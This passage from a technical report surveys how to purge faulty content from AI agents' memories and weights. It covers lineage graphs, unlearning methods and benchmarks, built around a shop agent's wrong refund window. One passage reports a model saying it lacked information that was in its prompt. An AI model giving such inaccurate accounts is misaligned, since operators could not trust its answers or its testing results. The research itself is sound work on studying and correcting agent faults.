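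| Method | Unwanted content suppressed | Other abilities kept | Repairs that passed the checks | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| Backflow method | 86.9% | 92.8% | 83.6% | 1.8 |
| LUNE | 86.4% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| NPO | 81.7% | 88.9% | 72.4% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 78.9% | 91.1% | 71.6% | 1.5 |

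Zhao and colleagues chose LUNE, which trains an adapter on negative examples, because it used the least compute and passed the most checks of the approximate methods. About one in seven of its repairs still failed. Retraining did better on every measure of quality but took 8.4 times as long. That might still be practical, since an adapter is much smaller than a full model.

The researchers then compared repairing the weights, repairing the stored objects, and doing both. When LUNE repaired only the weights, 83.4% of the agent's later actions still used invalid information because the old summaries and procedures were still available. When only the stored objects were repaired, no later actions used invalid information by this measure, but suppression in the weights was 12.5%, compared with 8.7% before any repair. Doing both reduced invalid use to zero and raised suppression to 86.4%. This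 agrees with the medical results, though the zero figure again depends on a complete lineage graph.

If the shop wants to train on its agent's notes, it could apply Bourtoule and colleagues' idea by training a separate adapter on each week's notes. After a fault, the operator could switch off the adapters trained on bad data and retrain them on clean notes, without trying to remove the error from the main model. The operator would have to do the same for later adapters if any of their training notes were derived from the error.

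### Recall from weights and from a database

Before choosing a repair, the operator needs to know where a wrong answer comes from. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) studied a model trained to look up facts in a database instead of memorising them. They asked each question with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the database switched off. If an answer persists with the database off, it must come from the weights or a guess, but if it persists after the deletion only while the database is on, it depends on other entries.

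In one experiment, researchers deleted facts 12,228 times across 13 databases, including every recorded alias for each fact. The model then gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases with the database off and in 0.7% to 13.6% with it on, depending on what else was stored. For example, after they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model found the same answer in an entry about the seat of the US government.

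The higher figure understates the problem, because the model hadn't answered most questions correctly even before the deletion. In the database with the most misleading neighbours, accuracy fell from about 33% to 14%, so roughly two fifths of the correct answers survived. The search settings probably contributed, because the software returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the question. An agent whose search can return nothing might recover fewer deleted answers.

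The very low recall from weights doesn't apply to an ordinary support model, because the tested model has only 382 million parameters and its training was designed to keep facts out of the weights. But the result supports designing a model that way. If the shop stores its refund policy in a database and never trains the model on it, cleaning up the database should fix most refund errors.

### Where the analogy fails

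External memory is usually much easier to repair than weights, because software can rebuild it from the original records and recorded lineage, sometimes exactly. A model's weights contain no such record, and each training step builds on the result of the one before, much as each version of a rolling summary builds on the last. An operator who treats a text store like a trained network accepts an approximate repair when a better one is available.

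Training towards uncertainty is also the wrong goal when the content to be removed is an error. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this can move a model from a twin that was never exposed to the error. Suppose the twin has learned the genuine policy and gives the answer "30 days" a probability of 0.9. A model trained to consider four refund windows equally likely gives it 0.25. The *total variation distance* between the two models, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any set of answers, is therefore at least 0.65. In general, if the twin gives a set of answers the probability ρ and the unlearned model gives it at most α, the distance is at least ρ − α.

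Cong and colleagues instead try to subtract only what the forgotten data added. For a question q and an answer y, they define its contribution Δ by

log p_twin(y | q) = log p_current(y | q) − Δ(y, q).

The twin doesn't exist, so the method has to estimate Δ. It trains one small helper model on the forgotten data and similar retained data, and another on that retained data alone. It subtracts the first helper's scores from the main model's and adds back the second's. In the shop, the first helper would learn both the error and the real refund policy, and the second only the policy, so the method should subtract mostly the error. The method had the best overall score in five of six settings on a benchmark of invented authors, but Cong and colleagues didn't test it on an agent's faulty notes.

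A shop that knows the right answer can take the simpler option of putting the 30-day policy in the prompt or training the model on it. Xu and colleagues' survey calls such targeted replacement *knowledge editing*, and treats it as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old information. Those traces, like other remains of an error, matter only if the agent starts using them.

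Unlearning alone may not stop an agent from answering questions about the removed content. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied three unlearning methods to two 8-billion-parameter models that had learned facts about invented authors. Afterwards, the models gave made-up answers instead of refusing. A shop that uses unlearning to remove "90 days" could end up with an agent that promises 60 days instead.

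The two problems also call for opposite uses of tools. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) counts it as a failure when an agent looks up a fact that its model was trained to forget, and trains the agent not to search for it. That makes sense for a customer's home address, but after the shop removes the wrong refund window, it wants the agent to look up the right one in the policy tool.

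## How far a purge must reach and how much sound memory it costs

Looking up the refund window in the policy tool helps little if the agent also retrieves R, an entry with the instruction to offer late refunds anyway. The software finds entries like R by following the lineage graph, so a purge reaches only the descendants that the graph records. MemoRepair's guarantee, for example, assumes a complete graph. Recording every possible dependency makes a purge safer, but the purge then also removes a lot of sound memory. The methods differ mainly in how they handle this trade-off.

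### Two rules for choosing parents

Ameur and colleagues give two rules for recording a new text's parents. The sound rule counts everything in the writer's prompt as a parent, so it requires only a log of the prompt and no knowledge of how the model works. The attributed rule counts only the three entries in the prompt whose embeddings are closest to the new text's.

In the refund case, no writer read more than three entries, so both rules give the same graph. The graphs could differ if the reflection step had read S together with eleven notes about unhappy customers. R, "Offer late refunds to calm customers", could easily be closer to three of those notes than to S, which is mostly about email and approvals. The attributed rule would then record no arrow from S to R, and a purge starting from N1 would leave R in use.

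This mistake can't happen under the sound rule, because a source can influence only its recorded descendants. Ameur and colleagues prove this by going through the entries in the order the agent created them. Let s be the source that the operator removes.

1. The other sources don't depend on s. The proof assumes this.
2. Take the earliest derived text, d, that is not a recorded descendant of s. None of d's parents can be s or a descendant of s, because d would then be a descendant too.
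3. Under the sound rule, d's parents are everything the model read when it wrote d. They are all sources, since d is the earliest text of its kind, and none of them depends on s.
4. The model's output depends only on its prompt, its weights and its random choices. So d doesn't depend on s either.
5. The same argument applies to the next such text, whose parents may include d, and so on through the whole memory.

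The result doesn't cover what the model's weights already contain, what other sources repeat, or copies that left the system before the purge. The first two exceptions are serious for a faulty agent. If the fault was in the model, it didn't start with N1. The same model wrote N2 and N3 and could have distorted them, even though neither has N1 as a parent. The operator therefore has to trace the descendants of everything the faulty agent wrote, not just those of the notes known to be wrong.

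Customers also repeat what the agent told them. A message such as "You gave me 90 days" is a source record with no parents, so the graph doesn't connect it to N1.

The software also has to log every prompt, including intermediate ones, which are easy to forget. In *Generative Agents*, for example, a faulty record can shape one of the questions behind a reflection without being among the memories that the search then returns. A log of only the final prompt would miss that influence. Tools that read the memory by another route would bypass the log entirely.

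### What each rule missed and erased

Ameur and colleagues applied both rules to the 35 secrets they had planted in long conversations. The table excludes what remained in database files and deleted vectors.

| What the purge removed | Secrets with a surviving trace | Entries erased | Derived memories among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 35 messages only | 22 | 35 | 0 |
| The messages and their attributed descendants | 3 | 56 | 21 |
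| The messages and their descendants under the sound rule | 0 | 526 | 491 |

The sound rule erased about half of the store's 967 derived memories to catch three more secrets, which had survived only as topics. When a larger model wrote the memories, the attributed rule missed 13 of 71 secrets, and these also survived only as topics. If the purged content is an error, a surviving topic can do as much harm as a copy, as R shows.

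The attributed rule can also erase many memories. Under this rule, one message had 166 descendants. When the researchers removed a random 1% of messages, the attributed rule erased 19.4% of the derived memories, compared with 74.8% for the sound rule.

By default, Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages, which causes similar losses. In a six-message run, removing two messages under the sound rule erased 10 of 11 memories. In a 60-message run, only 3 of 130 memories survived a purge.

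### Why the loss depends on fan-in

The fan-in f of a derived memory is the number of source records behind it, including those it inherits through earlier summaries. Suppose the operator removes each source with probability p, independently of the others. The memory survives only if all f of its sources do, which has probability

(1 − p)^f.

With f = 3.8 and p = 0.01, the share of memories that surv ​ive is 0.99^3.8 ≈ 0.963, so about 4% are lost. Ameur and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8% when a model with 7 billion parameters wrote up to three facts from each window of four consecutive messages, without seeing any earlier memories.

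The same model also wrote memories from whole sessions, with the three most similar earlier memories in its prompt. The sources of those earlier memories counted towards each new memory's fan-in, which raised the mean to 181.5. The researchers predicted a loss of 77.2% by applying the formula to each memory's fan-in and averaging the results. Applying it to the mean fan-in instead gives a loss of 84%, because only 0.99^181.5 ≈ 0.161 of the memories would survive.

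The two calculations differ because fan-in varies so much. Take two memories with fan-ins of 3 and 360, which also average 181.5. Their chances of survival are 97.0% and 2.7%, which average 49.9%, so the expected loss is about half, not 84%. Each additional source lowers the chance of survival by less than the one before, so a few memories with low fan-in raise the average survival rate more than the memories with very high fan-in reduce it.

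The measured loss was 73.0%, averaged over three random selections of messages. The remaining gap is probably due to chance. Memories built from whole sessions share many source messages, so removing one message can delete a large group of memories, and the loss varies a lot between selections. It was only 63% in the run that the researchers used to test answers.

### Small windows and answer quality

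Smaller prompts reduce the loss, but they could also produce worse memories. To test this, Ameur and colleagues varied how much text a 1.5-billion-parameter model received at once, then had it answer 60 questions from the memories alone. They scored each answer by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer.

| What the model reads each time | Model calls | Mean fan-in | Memories lost at 1% | Score before removal | Score after removal |
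|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 messages | 409 | 2.0 | 2.0% | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| 4 messages | 214 | 3.8 | 3.9% | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| 8 messages | 116 | 7.0 | 7.0% | 20.7 | 21.6 |
| 16 messages | 70 | 11.7 | 12.0% | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| A whole session and earlier memories | 38 | 126.2 | 64.4% | 12.9 | 10.5 |

Small windows gave better answers even before any removal, probably because the model left out fewer details. They need more model calls, but each call is short. The scores are all low because the model is small, and differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

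The larger model answered 1,323 questions, and the researchers scored only those whose evidence had survived the purge, so any fall in the score comes from losing sound memory. They also had the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages.

| Writer | No removal | 1% removed | 1% removed, then rewritten | 10% removed | 10% removed, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
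| Four-message windows | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

The strict rule nearly emptied the memory in the worst case, but rewriting the memories restored the answers each time. After the 1% removal, the model rewrote memories for 169 sessions in 19 minutes, or for 57 short windows. The loss is therefore mostly temporary if the shop has kept its source records.

Source records also help before the rewriting is done. In tests with the smaller model, removing 1% of the messages made searches less likely to find a passage from the right session. The success rate fell from 63.2% to 18.9% when the agent could search only derived memories, but from 79.5% to 70.2% when it could also search the original messages.

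### Faults that occupy a continuous stretch

The formula assumes that the removed records are scattered at random, but a faulty deployment writes in one continuous stretch. With 600 messages divided into 150 windows of four, an operator who removes 60 randomly scattered messages can expect to lose 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the windows. If the 60 messages are consecutive, they touch at most 16 windows, or 11%.

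The age of a fault matters more if the writers also read earlier memories, because each memory that draws on an affected one becomes affected too. If the fault is two days old, a purge can remove only what the agent wrote in those two days, but a year-old fault could have affected nearly everything written since. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues of a store of 100,000 objects, a typical message had 13,023 descendants when writers read earlier memories and nine when they read only original messages.

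Purging a faulty agent's content also differs from meeting a privacy request because the users' messages can stay. The researchers removed the users' own messages, so they were not available for rewriting. In the shop, the customers' messages from the two faulty days are mostly sound, and the operator can use them to write new notes.

### How much of the lineage an error needs

The sound rule ensures that a purge misses no influenced entry. For an error, the operator only needs to find the entries that are now wrong, which is a smaller group. In Chae and colleagues' supply-chain test with DeepSeek Flash as the assistant, the corrections had 2,630 descendants, counting a memory once for each correction it descended from. Only 682 of these, about a quarter, held a wrong answer.

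The researchers then asked a model which memories materially supported each stored conclusion, and recorded only those as parents. In chains of five steps, the resulting graph contained about half of the true descendants, but it reached 95–100% of the wrong conclusions at every chain length from one to five. A random graph with the same number of correct and incorrect arrows at each entry reached only about two thirds of them. An operator therefore can't judge a graph by how many true arrows it contains.

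The model's graph did so well because it nearly always contained a *certificate*, a set of facts that guarantees the conclusion by itself. Suppose the shop offers free shipping to members and on any order above $50, and the agent notes that a member's $70 order ships free. Membership alone guarantees this, so one arrow from the membership record is enough. If the order turns out to be worth $40, the conclusion is still right, and the software can leave it alone.

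If the membership record is wrong, the software must work out the conclusion again and read the order total as well, even though it recorded no arrow from the total. The total then becomes the new certificate. Chae and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps every conclusion consistent with the current facts if the agent reasoned correctly from its inputs, each record contains a certificate, and each repair reads every fact that the rule uses. When the researchers left out a quarter of the needed inputs, the share of wrong conclusions that the graph reached fell to 80%.

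A more obvious rule, recording only the facts without which a conclusion would fail, misses some wrong conclusions. In the shipping example it records nothing, because either fact alone is enough to support the conclusion, so the wrong conclusion would stay even if both facts were later corrected. In the supply-chain test, 21% of conclusions had no single decisive fact, and a graph built with this rule reached 83–85% of the wrong conclusions.

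Selective recording cut the number of conclusions that the software had to rewrite by 44–57%, with almost no loss of accuracy, so more sound memory stayed in place. But it didn't save money, because asking DeepSeek Flash about the support for each conclusion took about 100,000 tokens per episode, and the avoided rewriting saved about 2,500 at most.

Some conclusions cannot be saved once a fact they depend on is purged. In a public test where each answer required looking up several facts in turn, 94–100% of the affected conclusions changed. The refund date in N4 is also this kind of conclusion because it needs both the order date and the refund window. R is harder to judge because a free-text instruction has no fixed rule to show which facts are enough. Chae and colleagues leave narrative summaries to future work.

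### Recovering dependencies that nobody recorded

A graph can't help if the shop kept no log when the agent wrote its notes. Wang and colleagues supplied the arrows by hand in their tests of PACMI, and they call inferring them from the text of memories an unsolved problem. Some of the same researchers have since attempted it in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents StateGraph, a system that infers the arrows from an agent's history.

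A language model proposes pairs of entries that might be connected, using cues such as a shared order, a tool call that turned one entry into another, or words like "because". For each pair, it then checks whether the second entry would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. The dependency is strict if the second entry would fail, and weak if the first only contributes to its support. If neither applies, the software discards the pair.

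When a fact changes, StateGraph follows the strict arrows and invalidates an entry only if it finds no independent support. An entry that loses a weak support and has no other becomes uncertain. This partly solves the shipping problem. Membership and order total would both count as weak supports, so StateGraph would mark the conclusion uncertain if both failed. But StateGraph doesn't continue past a weak arrow, so later notes based on that conclusion would stay in use.

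In one test case, an order was addressed to 12 Elm Street. A courier label used that address, a Thursday delivery estimate used the label's route, and an email announcing the estimate was waiting to go out. When the customer changed the address, StateGraph invalidated the label, the estimate and the email, but kept an unrelated gift note.

Wang and colleagues wrote 50 such cases and removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

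| Version | Sound entries wrongly invalidated | Affected entries missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Without checking the proposed arrows | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Without looking for independent support | 21.0% | 10.0% |
| Every entry it reaches counts as outdated | 25.0% | 9.5% |
| Without following arrows beyond the first entry | 7.0% | 58.0% |

The fourth row shows the result of withdrawing everything derived. This caught slightly more of the affected entries than the full system did, but removed nearly five times as much sound memory. It may still be worthwhile if the operator can check and restore withdrawn entries.

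The 5.2% figure makes the full system look more precise than it is, because a store contains many more sound entries than affected ones. Judging from its other scores, roughly three in ten of the entries it invalidated weren't on the annotators' list. The graph was also far from complete, because the model proposed only 62.5% of the true dependencies and the rest never reached the checking step. Most of the missing dependencies presumably led to entries that the change didn't affect, since the system missed only 10.8% of the affected ones.

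The same model proposed the arrows, checked them and looked for other support, so it could repeat the same misunderstanding at each stage. Human annotators agreed closely on whether an entry was still valid, but only moderately on the type of dependency (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 means perfect agreement). The figures are only a first indication, because they come from 50 cases, with no significance tests and no record of how many runs the averages include.

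### Facts that the agent never read

Even an accurate log may lack what a repair needs. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, built graphs from what an agent had read. The tests used 120 workflows in purchasing, scheduling and resource allocation, each with about 15 linked decisions. The agent looked up records and made a plan, and a model then listed which fields of which records each decision depended on. After each of four updates to the facts, the software reconsidered only the decisions that the graph marked as affected. The plan counted as correct only if every decision was right.

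| Method | Correct plans, GPT-6 Luna | Correct plans, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsider every decision with all the facts | 99.4% | 100% |
| Use the graph built from the agent's reads | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| Use a correct graph supplied by the researcher | 98.0% | 100% |

The last row shows that the method works, but the graphs were incomplete. Sol did worse than Luna because it had looked up fewer of the relevant records, so its graph contained 82.4% of the true dependencies, compared with 94.9% for Luna. An agent that reads only what it needs works efficiently but leaves a poorer log for later repairs.

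The failures typically occurred when the agent had not read about the alternatives. If supplier A was acceptable at first, the agent had no reason to read about suppliers B and C. When A later became unacceptable, the graph identified the decision that needed to be redone but not the facts needed to redo it. The shop could have this problem with the wrong delivery fee, because an agent that chose a courier based on that fee may never have looked at the other couriers' prices.

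Retinraj also deliberately damaged the graphs for a smaller set of 30 workflows. When 30% of the dependencies were missing, neither model produced any correct plans. When each decision had one unnecessary dependency added, accuracy didn't fall, but the software reviewed about nine decisions per update instead of about six. Missing dependencies are therefore much worse than unnecessary ones, at least when the software can recompute whatever it reviews. These results provide part of what the PACMI researchers say is missing, a test of repairs on graphs with a known share of errors.

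With a directory of all records and field names, but not their values, the extraction model could list alternatives that the agent hadn't read. Using this directory on 60 new workflows, Sol got every plan right, while Luna got 84.8% right, compared with 99.6% when it reconsidered everything. Even for Sol, the total cost was only 4% lower than with full recomputation, because building the graph also takes model calls. If a store is small enough to recompute in full, the operator may not need a graph. These workflows had explicit rules and one correct answer for each decision, so ordinary notes would probably be harder to repair.

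Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about consent. If a person withdraws consent to the use of their data, the software has to find everything derived from it, but a log of what the writer read only approximates that set.

### Dependencies that pass through the user

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* applies the sound rule to ordinary chat histories. It describes DeLLM, a system that stands between the user and the model and chooses which earlier messages go into each prompt. DeLLM draws an arrow from each of those messages to the model's reply. When it deletes a message, it also removes everything reachable from that message along these arrows.

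This works only if the prompts are short. Many chat systems always include the latest exchange, so every reply depends on the one before it, and deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it. DeLLM instead retrieves at most five messages that are similar enough to the question, wherever they occur in the history.

In one test, users gave the model ten facts about themselves and then asked it to forget one. Before the request, the model answered every question about these facts correctly. Afterwards, it answered 2.5% of the questions about the forgotten facts correctly, close to the 1–1.7% for a model with no memory. It still answered all questions about the other facts.

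Deleting every message that resembled the unwanted fact worked much worse than DeLLM. Removing as much as DeLLM did required a similarity threshold so low that accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 25.8%. A somewhat higher threshold kept that accuracy at 86% but left 9% of the unwanted facts recoverable. The best threshold also varied between datasets, so an operator couldn't safely choose one in advance.

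Short prompts sometimes reduce answer quality. On long conversations between two people, DeLLM scored 79% and 69% with two models, compared with 84% and 76% when the models saw the whole conversation. On a collection of facts about invented authors, DeLLM scored higher, with 89% and 84% compared with 68% and 82%.

DeLLM's graph has no arrows into user messages, so if someone deletes "I live in Paris", DeLLM keeps "I usually run next to the river Seine", because the user wrote both. This gap matters more after a fault, because the graph would treat a customer's reply to the faulty agent, such as a promise to send an item back in May, as independent evidence that the return is allowed.

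The operator could add an arrow from each of the agent's replies to the customer's next message. This would catch such cases but also link every exchange in a conversation to the next, so one faulty reply would cause everything after it to be purged. It would be better to use these arrows only to select customer messages for checking, and to keep the messages, since they are genuine records of what the customer said.

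Summaries cause the same growth. If a summary of past conversations goes into every prompt, deleting any message it was based on affects all later replies. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* proposes rewriting the summary from its remaining sources and including summaries only where they are needed. These steps limit future damage but don't clean replies already generated with the old summary.

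### Limiting reach in advance

Security researchers face the same choice when they track untrusted or confidential content through an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that strict tracking can cause label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares labeling whole sessions with labeling single memories. Session labels miss nothing but make interactive agents impractical, while labels on single memories are usable but can miss a source, especially when an attacker disguises where content came from.

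*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a compromise in which the software finds the messages that influenced an answer and has the model rewrite the answer from those alone. The shop could treat derived memories the same way. If the reflection step had read S and eleven other notes, the software would pick the few that mattered and have the model rewrite R from them. A wrong choice does less harm than under the attributed rule. If the software wrongly leaves out S, the model no longer sees the 90-day window, so the new R probably won't mention late refunds. This method requires a second model call for each memory.

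The operator can also limit how many memories a single source can reach. Ameur and colleagues describe an earlier paper, *Recovery budgets for persistent AI-agent memory* (Ameur, Madani and Bouzefrane, 2026), that uses the lineage graph to limit the work needed to repair a memory after a source turns out to be wrong.

Reach and fan-in are linked. Counting every connection between a source and a derived memory gives the same total from either end, so

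mean number of memories reached = (number of derived memories × mean fan-in) / number of sources.

In the test with the smaller model, this gives 967 × 167.1 / 2,795 ≈ 58 memories per message. Ameur and colleagues also used the same log to calculate how far messages would have reached if the writer had read less.

| What the writer reads | Mean number of memories reached | Maximum | Memories lost when 1% of messages are removed |
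|---|---|---|---|
| The session and earlier memories | 58.2 | 234 | 74.8% |
| The session and the original messages behind those memories | 27.4 | 221 | 59.7% |
| The session only | 7.6 | 9 | 18.9% |

Replacing earlier summaries with the original messages helps only moderately, because the writer still reads about a hundred messages. If the writer is restricted to one session, each message can affect at most nine memories, so an operator would know the largest possible repair for any single bad message before a fault occurs. But no stored memory could combine facts from different sessions, so the agent would have to connect those facts each time it answers a question.

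## How to tell whether a purge has worked

A lineage graph can't show whether a purge succeeded, because a check based on it will miss any arrow that nobody recorded. Searching the remaining memory for "90 days" isn't enough either, since neither R nor N4 contains the phrase.

Asking the agent about the refund window is a better test but still incomplete, because the agent may look up the policy, correctly answer "30 days", and then follow R when an angry customer asks for a refund on day 45. A good test also has to check what the agent does.

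### Questions that bring back forgotten content

Yao and colleagues compared several methods for making an agent forget. In each episode, the agent read some unwanted content, used it in an answer and usually wrote a summary or plan from it. The researchers then applied each method to a copy of the same session and gave the agent a new task. They counted a leak if the content appeared in the answer, a tool call or a new memory. In a harder test with 30 episodes per collection, they asked six different questions and counted a leak if any of them brought the content back.

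| Method | One task, LongMemEval | One task, ToolSandbox | One task, AgentDojo | Any of six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Delete the stored record | 86% | 100% | 97% | not tested |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 100% |
| Remove the source, keep derived texts | 84% | 94% | 39% | 73–97% |
| Replay from the fault | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the stored record changed nothing because the running session still contained the content in the agent's answers, summary and plans. A support agent that starts each conversation afresh would lose some of these copies but keep any that a nightly job had saved.

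On AgentDojo, an agent instructed to forget unwanted content still revealed it in every episode when asked six questions, which included a direct request, a prompt to think step by step and a sentence to complete. Asking only what it had been told to forget revealed the content in 87–100% of episodes. The instruction had seemed to work perfectly only because the task never called for the content.

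That failure matters less when the purged content is an error than when it is a secret. A support agent that replies "I have instructions to ignore a 90-day refund window" hasn't promised anyone a refund. Leaks in tool calls are more worrying. On ToolSandbox, 98% of the leaks after record deletion were in the part of a tool call that determines where its effect goes. An operator who read only the agent's replies would have missed them.

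### Actions that reveal an unstated influence

In another test, Yao and colleagues looked for influence that never appears in words. A user ruled out one of two nearly equivalent providers and later withdrew that preference. The agent then had to choose between them. The researchers ran 30 of these episodes, each with the providers listed in both orders.

| Method | Agent avoids the excluded provider | Agent mentions the old preference |
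|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Delete the stored record | 100% | 0% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 100% | 0% |
| Delete the exact wording everywhere | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the source, keep derived texts | 80% | 0% |
| Replay from the fault | 32% | 0% |
| Never-exposed agent | 32% | 0% |

A text search would have passed every method in the table. Only the comparison with the never-exposed agent shows which ones worked.

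That comparison also provides the right baseline. The agent without the preference avoided the excluded provider only 32% of the time, rather than the 50% you might expect with two nearly equivalent providers, so it must have leaned slightly towards that provider for other reasons. Removing the source left avoidance at 80%, so the remaining influence was 48 percentage points. An assumed baseline of 50% would have put it at 30. With no baseline at all, an operator might count the 32% as failures even if the purge had been perfect.

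The same applies to the tools that score a test. Yao and colleagues also ran every question on the never-exposed agent and dropped any that produced false alarms. One of those dropped was judged by a language model, which reported a leak in 34% of cases where there was nothing to leak.

Deleting the exact wording failed because the agent had paraphrased the preference in its own summary. When the researchers added the provider's brand name to the list of forbidden words, avoidance fell to 35%. This method works only if the operator knows which words influence the agent, which is unlikely for an entry like R.

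*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a test that judges a purge by what the agent does afterwards and also checks whether its other abilities suffer. Its agents kept memory files while they learned to build towers from blocks. The world started with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but most agents discovered that they could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files and compared the agent with an intact copy over five one-hour runs on each of four goals. Its average fell from six towers to two, the number possible without the technique, and its scores on the other three goals didn't change. The test covered only one agent, and the erased knowledge was useful rather than wrong, but the same design would suit R.

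### Benchmarks that mainly test removal

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BEMULA, a benchmark of requests to an agent, such as to forget a home address. It contains 50 simulated dialogues with 135 requests and 1,742 questions. Each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests. A system usually gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it recalls that fact in the control version. Otherwise, a system that never stored anything would get a perfect score.

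The five groups of questions check whether the system remembers the facts when not asked to forget them, forgets them after being asked to, keeps three unrelated facts, can still learn a new fact of the same kind, and resists attempts to extract the old one. These attempts include role play, indirect questions and yes-or-no guesses. The table shows four of the five scores for some of the systems, all using the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

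| System | Remembers without a request | Forgets on request | Keeps unrelated facts | Withstands extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| A-MEM | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |

A request passes only if the system correctly answers every question about it and all three questions about unrelated facts. Across three models, no system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The standard is very strict because a request involves about 15 questions on average. A system with an independent 90% chance of answering each of 15 questions correctly would pass only about a fifth of its requests (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). But the individual scores in the table are also low.

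Most systems failed because they have no procedure for acting on a request to forget. A simple search-based memory, for example, stores "please forget my address" as another message. BEMULA is therefore weaker evidence about purges in which an operator deletes entries by explicit command.

LangMem forgot the most but kept only 20% of the unrelated facts. Xie and colleagues attribute this to excessive deletion, and LangMem did delete facts that nobody had asked it to forget. But that score also requires a correct answer in the control version, where LangMem recalled only half of the requested facts, so poor storage probably explains part of the loss.

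Refusals can also look like lost memory. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the whole conversation in its prompt, it failed 81 questions about unrelated facts. In 66 of those cases, it replied that it didn't have the information, although the information was in the prompt. An operator who asked only about the purged content would have counted such refusals as successes.

Lin and colleagues built AUBench to test removal from a model's weights, its memory and its tools together. After unlearning, the agents answered 200 questions about invented authors they should have forgotten and 3,800 about authors they should still know. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer:

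F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

A low score on the authors an agent was meant to forget doesn't necessarily mean that it forgot them. With one unlearning method, Qwen3-8B scored 20.9% on those authors from its weights alone and 4.1% when it could search for information. But it also scored only 5.3% on the authors it was meant to remember, and it gave blank answers to 58% of the questions about those it was meant to forget.

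The higher scores are also hard to interpret. Adding a memory raised the scores on forgotten authors in five of six comparisons. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory restored deleted facts, but they also report that it contained no record of those authors. Shared wording may account for some of the increase, since one answer about the wrong author still scored 16.9%.

A test for the refund error has to check the number itself, because word overlap would be useless here. "You can get a refund within 90 days" shares seven of its eight words with the correct sentence, so it would score 87.5%.

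### Benchmarks that also test correction

*LEDGER* (2026) distinguishes two properties that a memory system should have. After a *deletion*, the memory never returns the old fact, even for questions about the past. After a *supersession*, it no longer gives the old value as the current answer. The refund error calls for supersession because the shop still needs a record of what it promised customers on 2 March, and a test designed for secrets would count that record as a failure.

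BEMULA includes some requests to replace an old fact with a new one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, so correction was much easier than removal. But the old value usually stayed in memory, and no system scored above 30.5% when Xie and colleagues tried to extract it. Only some of these extraction attempts matter for a shop, because many customers will ask "It's 90 days, right?" but few will use role play to get at an old refund policy.

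Values that depend on a corrected fact are much harder to get right. *MEME* (2026) tests them with 100 simulated histories. For example, a user might tell the agent to switch to a certain medicine if they develop high blood pressure, and later report that they have. The agent should then name the new medicine. Six memory systems did so in only 3% of cases on average. When no rule supplied a new value, the systems should have said that the old one had become uncertain, and they did so in 2% of cases on average.

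Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across all of *MEME*'s tasks when it received only the relevant facts, so the questions are solvable. Most systems had stored both the rule and the change but failed to retrieve or use the change. The best-performing system had Opus 4.7 write the new value into a memory file as soon as it learned of the change, at about 23 times the usual cost. Replacing N1 with the correct refund window is therefore unlikely to fix the date in N4.

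In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) use the same histories to test deletion and correction. In one session of each history, the user changes one fact and asks the agent to delete another. They ask every question before and after that session, and a system gets credit only if it is right both times. There are 100 questions about deleted facts and 164 about values that depend on a changed fact.

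| Memory system | Deleted fact withheld | Dependent value updated |
|---|---|---|
| Recent history in the prompt | 0% | 0.61% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 2.44% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0% | 3.66% |
| Letta | 19% | 3.66% |
| MilaMem | 47% | 3.05% |

The earlier question is necessary to exclude facts the agent never knew. An agent with no memory did not reveal the deleted fact in 94 of 100 cases, but it scored zero because it had never known any of those facts.

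Some of the low scores reflect the test setup. For example, the software that connected Mem0 to the benchmark didn't make Mem0's own delete function available. Another language model graded the answers, and Goel and colleagues didn't compare its grades with human ones. The grading also rejects answers that give both the old and new values as alternatives. A strict grader might reject "30 days, not the 90 days we told you earlier", even though the shop would want its agent to say that.

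None of these benchmarks starts with a false note that a faulty agent wrote. In the correction tests, the old value was true until the user changed it. The agent's task after the correction is much the same, but a test of the refund error also has to cover the faulty agent's other errors.

### A test plan for the refund error

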